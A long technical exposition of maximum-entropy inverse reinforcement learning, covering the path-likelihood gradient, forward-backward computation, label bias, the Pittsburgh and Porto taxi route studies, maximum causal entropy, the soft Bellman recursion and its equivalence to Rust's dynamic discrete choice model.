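The derivative of $\log Z$ is the feature's average under the model, so the gradient is the observed feature total minus the expected one. If drivers use more interstate than the model predicts, the weight on interstate miles goes up. The gradient is zero when the totals match, which is the constraint we started from. Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies at that point.

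The log-likelihood $\ell$ is concave because its first term is linear in the weights and the term it subtracts, $\log Z$, is convex. The second derivative of $\log Z$ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals, and variances are never negative. This argument requires a reward that is linear in the weights and transitions that are deterministic, since the 2008 treatment of random transitions was an approximation. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey later replaced it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*.

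It also needs complete paths. Recall the colleague who can stay at the office, go to a noisy bar worth $w$, or go to a quiet library worth $-w$. If the observer follows her to the library, the log-likelihood is $-w - \log(1 + e^{w} + e^{-w})$, which is concave and correctly favours negative $w$. If the observer only sees her leave, the probability is

$$P(\text{out} \mid w) = \frac{e^{w} + e^{-w}}{1 + e^{w} + e^{-w}}$$

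This is 0.667 when $w$ is 0 and 0.883 when $w$ is 2 or −2, so there are again two peaks. The same information is still missing, and changing the likelihood cannot supply it.

Concavity doesn't guarantee unique weights either. The method gives a unique distribution over paths, but the weights are unique only if no combination of features has the same total on every path. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) write in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method gives unique reward parameters, which is true only under this condition. On the colleague's three routes home, minutes and lit kilometres always add up to 10, so the data determine only the difference between their weights.

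Sometimes no finite weights maximise the likelihood. If she takes the High Street every evening, the likelihood keeps rising as the weights make the other roads less probable. Ziebart and colleagues prevented this with a penalty on the squared weights, which also stops very specialised features from fitting the training trips exactly. The penalty matters more with more features, although *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that the bound on sampling error in the feature averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

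### Summing over paths without listing them

Both $Z$ and the expected features are sums over all paths. With four actions at each step, there are 1,048,576 paths of ten steps and more than a trillion of twenty. But paths that pass through the same state have the same possible continuations, so an algorithm can add up those continuations once and reuse the result.

Ziebart and colleagues do this with two passes over the network for each start and destination:

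1. In the backward pass, set $Z = 1$ at the destination. Then repeatedly set $Z_s = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)} Z_{s'}$ in every other state, where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. $Z_s$ becomes the total weight of all paths from $s$ to the destination.
2. In the forward pass, do the same from the start, which gives $F_s$, the total weight of all paths from the start to $s$.
3. Combine them. The expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is $D(s,a) = F_s\, e^{r(s,a)}\, Z_{s'} / Z_{\text{start}}$.
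4. For each feature, multiply $D(s,a)$ by the amount of the feature on that step and add up the results. Subtracting this from the observed total gives the gradient.

Only the last step depends on the number of weights. One pair of passes gives the expected use of every road, and these numbers can be used for every feature. Changing each weight in turn would instead require solving a new planning problem for every weight. The algorithm still has an inner loop, because it must repeat both passes whenever the weights change. It also needs a separate backward pass for each destination in the training data.

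The logarithm of $Z_s$ is the soft value of a state, which satisfies

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp\big(r(s,a) + V(s')\big)$$

The soft version includes every term in this sum, whereas an ordinary planner would take only the largest, so a state gains value from having many ways to continue. The probability of an action is $\exp(r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s))$, which is again a softmax. When outcomes are deterministic, maximum-entropy IRL therefore differs from goal inference over $Q^*$ only in the values that go into the softmax. The two agree exactly at the colleague's fork, because each turn leaves one way home.

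Transport researchers derived the same recursion in their recursive logit model of route choice. In this model, a traveller picks each road to maximise a utility that includes a random term the analyst cannot see. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains that when the random terms follow an extreme-value distribution, the expected maximum utility has the log-sum form above. The driver's apparent lapses are then responses to things missing from the data, such as the roadworks. *Global path preference and local response* (2023) describes the recursive logit and MaxEnt IRL as closely related mathematically. According to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), a key difference is that the recursive logit solves a system of linear equations for its values, while MaxEnt IRL iterates. The backward equations are linear in $Z$, so these are two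 ways of solving the same problem.

The algorithm in the original 2008 paper is less reliable than the version above. It starts the backward pass with a 1 in every state, not just at the destination. Snoswell and colleagues prove that it can give wrong feature expectations when outcomes are random. In their counterexample, every action leads to a random state, and the algorithm returns the same visit counts whatever the reward. In their test on a 16-square grid with slippery moves, the policy produced by its learned reward had a total loss in value of 634 across the states, compared with 55 for their exact algorithm. Ziebart confirmed to them that the published calculation was approximate.

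### The corridor with detours

In the long corridor, the agent wants goal A on the right and each step costs 1. Suppose it is one square away. The direct path takes one step. Another path takes three steps, going left once and then right twice. There are two paths with five steps, five with seven, and so on, each with a weight of $e^{-n}$ for $n$ steps:

$$Z = e^{-1} + e^{-3} + 2e^{-5} + 5e^{-7} + \dots = 0.439$$

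The direct path contributes 0.368 of this, so a step towards A has probability 0.368 / 0.439 = 0.839, where the softmax over $Q^*$ gave 0.881. The result is the same at any distance, because each extra square multiplies $Z$ by the same factor. If $\rho$ is that factor and $c$ the cost of a step, the backward equation becomes $\rho = e^{-c}(1 + \rho^2)$, which gives

$$\rho = \frac{e^{c} - \sqrt{e^{2c} - 4}}{2}, \qquad P(\text{towards A}) = \frac{e^{-c}}{\rho}$$

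Counting detours makes distance matter less. Each square further from the goal lowers $Q^*$ by 1 but lowers the soft value by only 0.824, since an agent further away also has more routes. Baker's values under a noisy policy make distance matter more, because they average in the reward lost to later mistakes and add nothing for the number of routes.

| Values in the softmax | Value lost per square | Probability of a step towards A | Posterior for A after two steps right |
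|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, $Q^*$ | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Noisy policy | 1.199 | 0.917 | 0.992 |
| Soft | 0.824 | 0.839 | 0.964 |

The formula for $\rho$ has no real solution when a step costs less than $\ln 2$ (about 0.693), because $e^{2c}$ is then less than 4. Each extra step roughly doubles the number of possible walks but multiplies the weight of each by $e^{-c}$. If $e^{-c}$ is more than one half, longer walks contribute more in total than shorter ones, and $Z$ is infinite. At exactly $\ln 2$, the agent steps left or right with equal probability. The softmax over $Q^*$ has no such limit and gives a step towards A a probability of 0.80 at the same cost.

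On an open grid with four moves from each square, the limit rises to $\ln 4$, about 1.386 per step. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that $Z$ can diverge even when every reward is negative. $Z$ always converges if paths have a maximum length or later rewards count for less. The paper adds that the best-fitting weights must give a finite $Z$ if every demonstration reached its destination. But a gradient method may pass through weights where $Z$ diverges before it reaches the best-fitting ones. Engineers met this problem again in 2023 on a worldwide road network.

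### Three routes and label bias

The original paper's argument against the softmax over $Q^*$ is based on a small example. Three routes from A to B have the same total reward. Routes 1 and 2 share a first stretch of road and then split, while route 3 is separate from the start.

At A, a driver has two actions with the same $Q^*$, so the softmax gives each a probability of one half. Where the shared road divides, the softmax splits its half equally between routes 1 and 2, so they get 25 per cent each and route 3 gets 50 per cent. Under maximum entropy, all three get one third. Suppose every route has a reward of −2, and routes 1 and 2 collect −1 of it on the shared road. The backward pass gives $Z = 2e^{-1} = 0.736$ at the point where the road divides. At A, the shared road has a weight of $e^{-1} \times 0.736 = 0.271$ and route 3 has a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.135$, so the driver takes the shared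 road with probability two thirds.

The softmax result also depends on the direction of travel. If routes 1 and 2 stay apart until they reach B, a driver going back from B to A chooses among three roads at once and takes each with probability one third. The roads are the same in both directions, and only the points where the driver chooses between them differ.

Researchers who label sequences of words call this label bias. The $Q^*$ model compares a path only with the alternatives at each junction, never with paths that branched off earlier, so a path with many junctions loses probability at every one. As a result, the best path may not be the most probable. If route 3's reward drops slightly to −2.2, the $Q^*$ model still gives it 45 per cent and the two better routes 27.5 per cent each. Maximum entropy gives route 3 29 per cent and the other two 35.5 per cent each.

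This affects the inferred reward as well as prediction. Suppose drivers use the three routes equally. An analyst who fits the softmax over $Q^*$ expects 50 per cent of them to take route 3, and will wrongly conclude from its lower share that the route is worse by $\ln 2$. With a reward of −1 per minute, that is equivalent to a delay of about 42 seconds.

### When routes are nearly the same

Whether drivers would use the routes equally depends on how different the routes are. Economists call this the red bus and blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between a car and a red bus and takes each half the time. If the bus company paints half its buses blue, a model that treats every option separately predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, although the commuter has no reason to drive less. Gerard Debreu raised this kind of objection in 1960 to psychologist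 Duncan Luce's choice rule, on which the exponential model builds.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, apply the problem of near-duplicate options to paths. If two equally good paths go around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, maximum entropy gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first, cuts the left path's probability to 0.25. This problem occurs throughout spaces of robot movements, because any movement has countless slight variations and some kinds of movement have more than others.

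Their alternative divides the exponentiated reward of each path by a measure of how many other paths have similar features:

$$P(\zeta) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\zeta))}{\sum_{\zeta'} s(\zeta, \zeta')}$$

The similarity $s$ is highest for paths with the same features and decreases as the distance between their features grows. Three identical paths then share the probability that one of them would have alone.

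In an online experiment, 40 people chose among paths across a grid with one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent of them went left. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two more paths on the right. The exponential model predicted that 23 per cent of them would go left, and the new model predicted 47.5 per cent. The observed share was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the first prediction but not from the second. That share would match a model in which the three similar paths on the right counted as about 1.3 paths. However, the samples are small, and the test treats the 23 per cent as exact although it is calculated from the choices of the first 40 people.

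Bobu and colleagues also found cases in which the ordinary exponential model worked better. In simulations, each model recovered the reward more accurately when the simulated person followed that model. They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm and inferred rewards from the movements, using random samples of possible movements to approximate $Z$. With single demonstrations and small samples, the rewards inferred with the new model varied less from one sample to the next on two of the three tasks. With everyone's demonstrations pooled, the rewards inferred with the ordinary model were more consistent.

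The softmax over $Q^*$ avoids counting duplicate paths separately only when they happen to share a first step. It gives the left path a probability of 0.5 if the three right-hand paths share their first step, but 0.25, as maximum entropy does, if they separate at the start. Drivers who see routes 1 and 2 as two versions of one route may well choose route 3 50% of the time and the other two 25% each. An analyst using maximum entropy would then infer an advantage of $\ln 2$ for route 3 that doesn't exist, the reverse of the earlier error.

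Maximum entropy is therefore the better model when the routes are real alternatives, such as two bridges over a river. It is inaccurate when the map splits one alternative into many, for instance by listing a service road beside a main road. Fixing this requires measuring the overlap between routes, which neither model does. *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025) describes one way to reduce the error, which is to add a feature for each road based on how much traffic the model expects there. This method still sums over paths but changes the reward, so the weight on that feature describes how people perceive the options and should not count as a preference.

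### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and about 900,000 actions, one for each transition between segments. The researchers fitted the GPS readings to the roads and divided them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, noisy or cyclic, then trained on 20 per cent of the rest and tested on the other 80 per cent (7,403 trips).

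Every trip had a known destination, where costs stopped accumulating. Trips to different destinations were therefore different MDPs, but they all shared one set of weights. The 22 features counted the miles driven by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each type (straight, left, right, hard left and hard right).

The study compared maximum entropy with three other approaches. The simplest predicted the fastest route. The second, maximum margin planning, fitted weights to make each observed route score better than its alternatives by a clear margin, and gave no probabilities. The third was the softmax over $Q^*$. The researchers tested two predictions from this model, its most likely path and the path with the highest total reward under its fitted weights.

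| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Softmax over $Q^*$, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over $Q^*$, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route comes from learning weights at all. Changing the likelihood adds about 1.5 percentage points of matched distance. Nearly a third of that gain comes from replacing the softmax model's most likely path with the path that has the highest reward under its learned weights, as we would expect from label bias. The rest comes from better weights. The differences are statistically significant but might be too small to matter to a navigation company.

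The gap in log probability is more impressive, since it means that maximum entropy made a typical trip about 2.9 times as probable as the softmax model did. But in training, the researchers normalised only over a class of "reasonably good paths", which was faster and limited the number of cycles. The paper does not define this class or explain whether the softmax model had the same restriction in the comparison. If it did not, some of its probability went to absurd routes that the maximum-entropy model excluded. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the log probabilities are for the training trips or the withheld ones.

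Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar study on taxis in Porto, with 292,604 road segments, 14 features and 19,359 trips. Training took about eight hours on a 24-core machine. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than the shortest path did, but the algorithm published in 2008 did much worse than the shortest path. The Pittsburgh study used a restricted class of paths, so its results don't necessarily conflict with those from Porto.

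The Pittsburgh problem was, as far as its researchers knew, the largest IRL problem of its time by amount of data. Its state space was large, but it had only 22 weights, and Ramachandran and Amir had already sampled rewards with 1,000 dimensions. Ziebart and colleagues used many more weights the same year by adding a separate feature for every road segment, so that the model could learn that drivers avoid a particular street for reasons not in the data. They also added traffic reports and let the weights vary with the time of day. The two passes still gave the gradient for all these weights at once.

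With this larger model and 80 per cent of the trips for training, the predicted routes matched 82.6 per cent of the distance, compared with 72.5 per cent for the fastest route. The model also predicted 93.2 per cent of turns correctly when it knew the destination. A simpler model that counted past turns at each junction reached 86.2 per cent at best. Counting turns separately for each destination did not help. With a fine grid of 2000 by 2000 destination cells, accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent because most combinations of junction and destination had never occurred. Learning weights for roads avoids this shortage, because every trip along a road provides evidence about its weight, whatever the destination.

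### Inferring the destination

So far the destination was known and the reward was not. Once the weights have been learned, an observer can turn the problem round and infer the destination of an unfinished trip, which is goal inference with a learned reward. If a driver has travelled from A to B, the probability of that part of the path for a given destination is its exponentiated reward times $Z_{B \to \text{dest}} / Z_{A \to \text{dest}}$. The reward of the part already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

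$$P(\text{dest} \mid \text{path from A to B}) \;\propto\; \frac{Z_{B \to \text{dest}}}{Z_{A \to \text{dest}}}\; P(\text{dest})$$

Here $Z_{A \to \text{dest}}$ is the total weight of all paths from A to the destination. The ratio is high if the driver has made good progress towards that destination and low if she has moved away from it.

For the colleague who has just turned right, with a reward of −1 per minute, the ratio is 2.36 for home and 19.7 for the gym. With even prior odds, the probability that the colleague is going to the gym is 0.89. This agrees with the softmax over $Q^*$, which made a right turn about eight times as probable for a driver going to the gym as for one going home.

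The formula depends only on where the trip began and where the driver is now. The posterior is the same for two drivers who reach B from A by different routes, however strange one of the routes was. That is reasonable if odd routes are noise, but an observer might take a long loop past the school as evidence of the driver's plans. The starting point still matters in Baker's mazes, where a gap that the alien ignored would make $Z_{A \to \text{dest}}$ large for goal B and so lower its ratio, in line with people's judgements.

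The formula also reduces the computation needed for a long list of goals. Inverse planning needed a plan for each goal, but here one forward pass from A and one from B give the sums for every possible destination. Some paths in these sums go through the destination and come back, which multiplies both sums by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested this on trips that ended at one of five places around Pittsburgh, with a prior based on how often each place occurred in the training data. In its illustrated example, the driver heads west, which makes the three eastern destinations very improbable. The route so far fits both western destinations, so the posterior is split between them mainly according to the prior. The paper reports accuracy only as a curve over the first 40 per cent of the route, with an accuracy axis from 0.4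 to 0.9. Inferring which of five known destinations a driver is heading for is similar to inferring which of three marked goals an agent is heading for in Baker's mazes, and much easier than predicting where a taxi will go in a whole city.

Ziebart and colleagues also tried the harder problem, with no fixed list of destinations, on 1,881 withheld trips. They compared their model with a Markov model based on past turns and with an earlier system that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers try to save travel time. The table gives the average error in kilometres after different fractions of the trip.

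| Model and estimate | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, 10 × 10 grid | 9.31 | 8.50 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 7.09 | 6.74 |
| Travel-time system, 80 × 80 grid, mean | 8.69 | 7.27 | 5.28 | 4.46 | 3.95 | 3.69 |
| Maximum entropy, most probable destination | 11.18 | 8.63 | 6.63 | 5.44 | 3.99 | 3.13 |
| Maximum entropy, mean | 6.70 | 5.81 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.98 | 3.32 |

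The learned reward helps most early in the trip. By 60 per cent of the way, the travel-time system does slightly better, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, claim an advantage only near the beginning and the end. Early on, how the destination is estimated matters more than which model is used. After 10 per cent of the trip, the single most probable destination is wrong by 11.18 km on average, while the posterior mean location is wrong by 6.70 km. The method keeps no posterior over the reward weights, so the destination probabilities ignore uncertainty about what the drivers value.

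## Uncertain outcomes and maximum causal entropy, 2010

The 2008 path formula assumes that each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, the agent chooses only its actions, and chance determines the rest of the path. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* handled this case with an approximation under which agents seem to choose the random outcomes too. Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010) replaced that approximation with the principle of maximum causal entropy, which is designed for settings where information arrives over time. Under this principle, the agent chooses actions according to a softmax over their values, as in goal inference. Economists had been using the same formula since 1987.

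### When luck looks like a choice

The 2008 derivation starts by supposing that chance has settled in advance where every action in every state would lead. Given one such set of outcomes, the problem is deterministic and the path formula applies. Averaging over all possible sets then gives the probability of a path. There are usually far too many sets to do this, so the paper assumes that the partition function $Z$ is the same for all of them, which gives

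$$P(\zeta) \approx \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\zeta))}{Z(w)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or toss a fair coin for a reward of 4 on heads and −4 on tails. The toss has an expected reward of 0, so a softmax over expected rewards gives it a probability of $1/(1+e)$, or 0.27. Under the 2008 formula, the sure reward has a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$ and the toss has a weight of $\tfrac12 e^4 + \tfrac12 e^{-4} = 27.31$, so the toss gets a probability of 0.91.

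The assumption about $Z$ fails badly here, since $Z$ is 57.3 if the coin is going to land heads and 2.7 if it is going to land tails. Dropping the assumption would not fix the model, because the agent would then act as if it knew how the coin would land before deciding whether to toss it. It would toss with probability 0.95 if the coin was going to land heads and 0.007 if it was going to land tails, or 0.48 on average.

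The formula gives the path "toss, heads" a probability of 0.909 and the path "toss, tails" only 0.0003. No policy could produce this distribution, because even one that always tosses the fair coin would get heads only half the time. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states the general problem that the best distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the environment's own transition probabilities.

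Gleave and Toyer describe the error in the 2008 model as letting an agent secure an outcome of probability $p$ in exchange for a penalty of $-\log p$. The penalty for heads is $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the toss is worth about 4 − 0.69 = 3.31. They illustrate this with a simplified example from Ziebart's thesis, in which a safe path reaches the goal in two steps and a shortcut reaches it in one step half the time. The goal is worth 1, and the shortcut's other outcome is worth −100. If the agent collects these rewards on arrival and a reward one step later counts for a fifth as much, the 2008 formula gives the shortcut a probability of 0.53, even though its expected reward is −49.5.

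An observer who fits the 2008 formula to cautious behaviour will learn the wrong reward. Suppose an agent takes the sure reward 73 times out of 100 and wins as many of its coin tosses as it loses. A softmax over expected rewards fits this behaviour with a weight of about 1 on each unit of reward. The 2008 formula fits it with a weight of about 0.03, as though the agent hardly cared about the reward. Even then, the formula predicts that the agent will toss the coin 49 per cent of the time, and no weight, positive or negative, would lower that prediction appreciably.

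The error is smaller when less depends on chance. The level crossing between the High Street and the colleague's home delays her by four minutes on one evening in four, or one minute on average. The 2008 formula counts this delay as 0.28 minutes and gives a left turn a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.71. The Pittsburgh taxi study treated road transitions as deterministic, so this problem did not affect its results.

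### Causal entropy

The repair starts with a different measure of how random the agent's behaviour is. The causal entropy of the actions $A$ given the states $S$ is

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1})\right]$$

Each action is conditioned only on the current state and on earlier states and actions. Ziebart and colleagues took this idea from work in information theory on communication channels with feedback.

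Ordinary conditional entropy would also condition each action on later states. In the coin example, an observer who knows that the agent ended up with 4 or −4 knows that it tossed the coin, so the conditional entropy of its choice is zero, however unpredictable the choice was beforehand. The causal entropy is 0.58 if the agent tosses with probability 0.27.

The entropy of whole paths has the opposite fault, because it includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's. Gleave and Toyer show that it equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Osa and colleagues call the transition term "bonus entropy", and a method that maximises the total will favour actions because their outcomes are uncertain. For example, an agent might choose between tossing a fair coin and taking an option with one certain outcome, with no reward for either. Maximising path entropy makes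 it toss the coin two times in three, because two of the three possible paths involve a toss, whereas maximising causal entropy makes it toss half the time.

The old and new methods are closer than this suggests. Snoswell and colleagues proved that the 2008 formula is the exact solution of another problem. Among all distributions over paths that match the features, it is the one that departs least from the environment's own transition probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That distribution is free to bias the coin. If we add the requirement that the coin stay fair, every permitted distribution has the form $P(\zeta) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The transition probabilities then cancel in the divergence, leaving

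$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = -H(A \,\|\, S)$$

If the agent cannot change the probabilities of outcomes, minimising the divergence is the same as maximising causal entropy. The 2008 model and its replacement therefore differ only in this constraint.

### The soft Bellman recursion

The new problem is to find the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the observed feature averages, given the true transition probabilities. As before, each feature constraint has a multiplier $w_i$, which serves as that feature's reward weight. For fixed weights, we want the policy with the highest expected reward plus causal entropy, which we can find by working backwards from the last step.

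Suppose that at the last step the available actions have rewards $x_a$, and let $q_a$ be the probability of choosing action $a$. We want to maximise $\sum_a q_a x_a - \sum_a q_a \log q_a$ while keeping the probabilities summing to one. With a multiplier $\eta$ for that condition, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x_a - \log q_a - 1 - \eta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q_a = \frac{e^{x_a}}{\sum_b e^{x_b}}$$

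This is a softmax. It follows that $x_a - \log q_a$ equals $\log \sum_b e^{x_b}$ for every action, so this number is also the maximum itself. It is the soft value of the state, and it sums up everything the agent can expect from there on. One step earlier, the agent faces the same problem, except that $x_a$ now includes the average soft value of the next state. Repeating the argument gives the soft Bellman recursion:

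$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

If we replace the log-sum with a maximum, we get ordinary value iteration, the standard planning algorithm for MDPs.

The 2008 recursion has $\log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}$ where the new one has $\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$. It exponentiates the values before averaging over outcomes, and the new recursion averages the values themselves. The logarithm of an average exponential is never less than the plain average, so the old recursion can overvalue a random action but never undervalue it. The two agree when the outcome is certain or when all outcomes are equally good. (An intermediate version by Ziebart and colleagues in 2009 has $Z$ in the exponent where the 2010 recursion has $\log Z$. This is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts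 the paper's own formula for certain outcomes.)

Fitting the weights takes a backward and a forward pass after every change, as it did on the road network. The backward pass now uses the soft Bellman recursion to compute the policy. The forward pass then uses that policy and the true transition probabilities to compute how often the agent would take each action in each state.

Ziebart and colleagues also proved that predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy gives the smallest worst-case loss across all behaviour consistent with the observed feature averages. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The 2008 treatment of random outcomes has no such guarantee. But the theorem assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the true feature averages, which a small sample does not provide.

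They tested the method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. The training data were five flights of 100 time steps each, made by adding noise to a hover controller. Maximum margin planning, which the taxi study had also used for comparison, learned a cost function whose optimal controller performed poorly, because no optimal flight matched the noisy ones. The controller based on the causal model's cost function did at least as well as the demonstrations when measured by the true cost. This shows that the method can learn from imperfect demonstrations, but the comparison did not include the 2008 model, so it gives little evidence of how much the causal correction contributed.

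### When the fit stays concave

Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the feature expectations of a policy. The soft value of the starting state is the best achievable total of reward and entropy, so the quantity to maximise is

$$\ell(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - V_w(s_0), \qquad V_w(s_0) = \max_\pi \big[\,w \cdot \mu(\pi) + H(\pi)\,\big]$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy. For any one policy, the expression in brackets is a straight line in $w$. The maximum of many straight lines is convex, so $\ell$ is concave even when transitions are random. As in the deterministic case, this requires a reward that is linear in the weights and feature totals for complete paths, and the observer must now know the transition probabilities too.

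With random outcomes, however, $\ell$ is not quite the log-likelihood of the observed actions. Gleave and Toyer show that the two agree, up to a constant, if the outcomes in the demonstrations occur exactly as often as the transition probabilities imply. This condition is reasonable for a large dataset but can fail badly for a small one.

Suppose the colleague who may like or dislike noise now needs a bus to reach the noisy bar, worth $w$ to her, or the quiet library, worth $-w$. Half the time the bus doesn't come and she goes home. Going home and staying at the office are both worth 0. One evening she leaves and the bus doesn't come. Under the model, she leaves with probability 0.59 if $w$ is 0 and 0.73 if $w$ is 2 or −2. The likelihood is therefore lowest at $w = 0$, where she is indifferent to noise, and higher on both sides. But her feature total for the evening is zero, so $\ell$ is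 highest at $w = 0$. Over many evenings, the bus will come about half the time, her choices in town will show what she likes, and the two criteria will converge.

Convexity also depends on the choice of variables. Gleave and Toyer point out that the search over weights is convex, but the search over policies is not convex in general when written in terms of action probabilities at each step. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, use the long-run frequency of each state and action instead. This makes the problem convex for linear rewards, even when each agent responds to the behaviour of a large population, though they assume that behaviour is known. When Ziebart and colleagues tried to learn the rewards of several interacting agents at once, the problem was not convex unless the agents shared a reward,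 so they updated one agent at a time. Convexity is also not guaranteed when the reward is not linear in its parameters, which became a practical concern once researchers used neural networks.

### Two softmax policies

Goal inference and the causal model now have the same form. Each computes a value for every action, averages over random outcomes, and puts the results through a softmax. Goal inference never had the 2008 problem with gambles, because it always averaged values before exponentiating them. What separates the models is the value they give to the next state, shown here with beta at 1 for a state with two actions:

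| Model | Value of the next state | Actions worth 0 and 0 | Actions worth 0 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over $Q^*$ | $\max_b Q(s',b)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Baker's noisy values | $\sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\,Q(s',b)$ | 0 | −0.238 |
| Maximum causal entropy | $\log \sum_b \exp Q(s',b)$ | 0.693 | 0.127 |

The softmax over $Q^*$ describes an agent that may err now but will act optimally from the next step on. The causal model assumes that the agent stays equally noisy at every later step. Baker's model assumes this too, but it accounts only for the reward lost to later mistakes. The causal model also adds the entropy of the later choices, which is 0.365 in the last column and exceeds the lost reward of 0.238.

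With beta written out, the soft value becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_b \exp(\beta\,Q(s',b))$. It exceeds the maximum Q-value by at most $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$ for $n$ actions, so the two models converge as beta grows. When beta is lower, the excess can build up over many steps, but it changes the agent's choices only if it is larger after some actions than after others. This is why the models agree at the colleague's fork. Some later methods, including a planner for the worldwide road network, can interpolate between the two policies.

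When transitions are deterministic, the causal model gives back the path distribution of 2008. The probability of a path is the product of its action probabilities, and all the soft values between the start and the end cancel:

$$\prod_t \exp\big(r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp V(s_0)}$$

The soft value at the end is zero, and $\exp V(s_0)$ is the partition function $Z$. In the example of three equal routes, the soft value where two of them divide is $\log 2$ higher than the value of either route from there, which makes the three routes equally likely. The softmax over $Q^*$ leaves out the $\log 2$. The causal model also normalises its probabilities separately at each junction, yet it makes the routes equally likely, so label bias comes from using the wrong values.

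When transitions are random, the soft values no longer cancel, because the policy uses the average soft value over possible next states, while the path contains only the state that followed. The probability of a whole path then has no simple formula, and the observer has to use the recursion.

### Rust's dynamic discrete choice

In 1987 the economist John Rust published a model of how the maintenance chief of a city bus company decided when to replace engines. An optimal agent in an MDP normally has one best action in each state, so the model needs a source of variation in actions, as goal inference did. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this variation to factors the analyst cannot observe, as in the recursive logit.

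In Rust's model, each action yields its ordinary reward plus a random shock, which the agent knows before choosing. The shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow a Gumbel distribution, the extreme-value distribution used in the recursive logit. The agent always picks the best action, taking into account that new shocks will arrive later.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the entropy model predict the same behaviour. He gives the shocks a mean of zero and the standard scale, gives entropy a weight of one, and discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below one. The proof runs as follows:

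1. An action's total value is $Q(s,a)$ plus its shock. The probability that every total is below some number is the product of the separate probabilities, and for Gumbel shocks this product is another Gumbel distribution. The average of the best total is therefore $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, which is the soft value.
2. Integrating over the shocks gives the probability that action $a$ has the best total, which is $\exp Q(s,a) / \sum_b \exp Q(s,b)$. This is the softmax.
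3. Before the agent sees its next shocks, arriving in state $s'$ is worth the average found in step 1. The action values therefore satisfy the soft Bellman recursion, with $\gamma$ multiplying the value of the next state.
4. Changing all the values by at most some amount changes the log-sum by no more than that amount. Each pass of the recursion thus shrinks the gap between any two candidate solutions by a factor of at least $1/\gamma$, so there can be only one solution. Both models have the same $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution over observed paths.

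If the shocks have a different mean, all the action values shift by a constant and the policy stays the same. When $\gamma$ is zero, so only the present counts, the model reduces to the ordinary multinomial logit, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. Kang's proof follows one in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* credits Mai and Jaillet with establishing the equivalence in 2020.

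The entropy term can also be read as the average shock for the action the agent chooses. Given that the agent has chosen action $a$, the average shock for that action is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. An agent rarely picks an unattractive action, and when it does, the shock favouring that action must have been large. In the coin example, the agent tosses with probability 0.27, and the average shock for the toss is then 1.31. When it takes the sure reward, the average shock is 0.31. Including the shock, each action is worth 1.31 on average when chosen, which is the soft value. More options raise the soft value because they give the agent more chances of a favourable shock.

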